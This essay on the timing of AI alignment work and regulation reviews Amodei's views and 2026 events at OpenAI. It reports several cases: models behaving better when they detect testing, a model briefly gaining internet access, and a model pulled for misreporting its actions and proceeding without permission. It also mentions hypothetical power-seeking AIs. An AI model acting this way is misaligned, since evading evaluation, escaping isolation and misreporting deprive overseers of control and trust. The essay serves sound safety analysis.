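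A rule against long horizons would have to specify something inspectors can check. They can't directly see how far ahead an agent's goals extend, but they could read the training code to see whether rewards affect earlier actions, and so tell whether a company had used a method like MONA. The model could still have learned long-term goals elsewhere, so inspectors would also need to test its behaviour.

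The rules that companies have called for are less specific. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), advocates mandatory national safety requirements based on AI systems' capabilities. Such requirements wouldn't necessarily favour a myopic system over an equally capable one with distant goals.

Amodei wants to begin with transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which he hopes will reveal how serious the risks are. He thinks legislation is necessary because the least responsible companies can endanger everyone, but that stricter rules should wait for stronger evidence. Rules written too soon could waste time without improving safety and cause a backlash. This approach is sensible if the evidence comes before a disaster. But until stricter rules exist, a company can choose the more dangerous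 design, disclose that choice, and still comply with a transparency law.

### Rejecting inevitability and still doing the work

Amodei rejects the claims that AI will inevitably seek power and that misalignment is probable from first principles. He says people who think otherwise mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He thinks they assume that a model pursues one narrow goal, when real models pick up many humanlike motives from their training text.

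He still thinks alignment work is urgent because training unpredictably produces many strange behaviours, and he expects some of them to be persistent and destructive. A model might conclude that it is playing a video game it can win only by defeating everyone else. Or it might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for how people treat animals. Such a model would need to plan, but it wouldn't need an evolved drive or a task that gave it a reason to want power. The case for early work therefore doesn't depend entirely on instrumental convergence.

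Amodei also doubts that testing before release is enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some of its tests that it was being tested. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it, and its behaviour got worse. Trial and error is less reliable if models behave better when they think they are being tested, even if they have no long-term plan to deceive.

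Amodei recommends better training methods, research on the inner workings of networks, monitoring with public disclosure of problems, and legislation, and he is optimistic that together these can deal with the risk. His company sells AI and benefits if people believe the danger is real but manageable, so his optimism deserves some caution. But his argument for doing the work doesn't depend on that optimism, only on a credible chance of disaster and some hope that research will reduce it.

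### Is it still early?

By the time Amodei wrote his essay, companies were already selling AI agents, and later in 2026 safety problems began to delay new ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's growing concern that August to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment".

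In September OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them briefly gained limited access to the internet. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that training resumed on 1 October with tighter controls. OpenAI also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said in an interview that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission.

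Around the same time, OpenAI set out how developers could make a safety case for training a new model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI companies did. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI had introduced them by November. But the company acknowledged that it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depended heavily on restricting what its models could access.

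A company can't write a convincing safety case for a model that might hide its aims unless someone knows how to check for hidden aims. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups to examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will investigate whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo and METR, another of the four, had spent years studying such questions before OpenAI needed their help, which is the kind of early investment Ord recommended.

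Alignment work on agents that escape their isolation or misreport their actions is no longer early. Some of it came late, since OpenAI had to delay its research while it strengthened its safeguards. Work on systems that could permanently disempower humanity is still about 12 years early by Ord's median date, but it may be hardly early by Amodei's estimate. He wrote in January that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be one or two years away.

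LeCun and Ng advised against trying to solve the safety problems of machines that nobody had built. Companies already have AI agents, so this advice is no reason to delay safety work on them. For more capable systems, how far we can follow it depends on whether people will be able to notice and correct the systems' failures.
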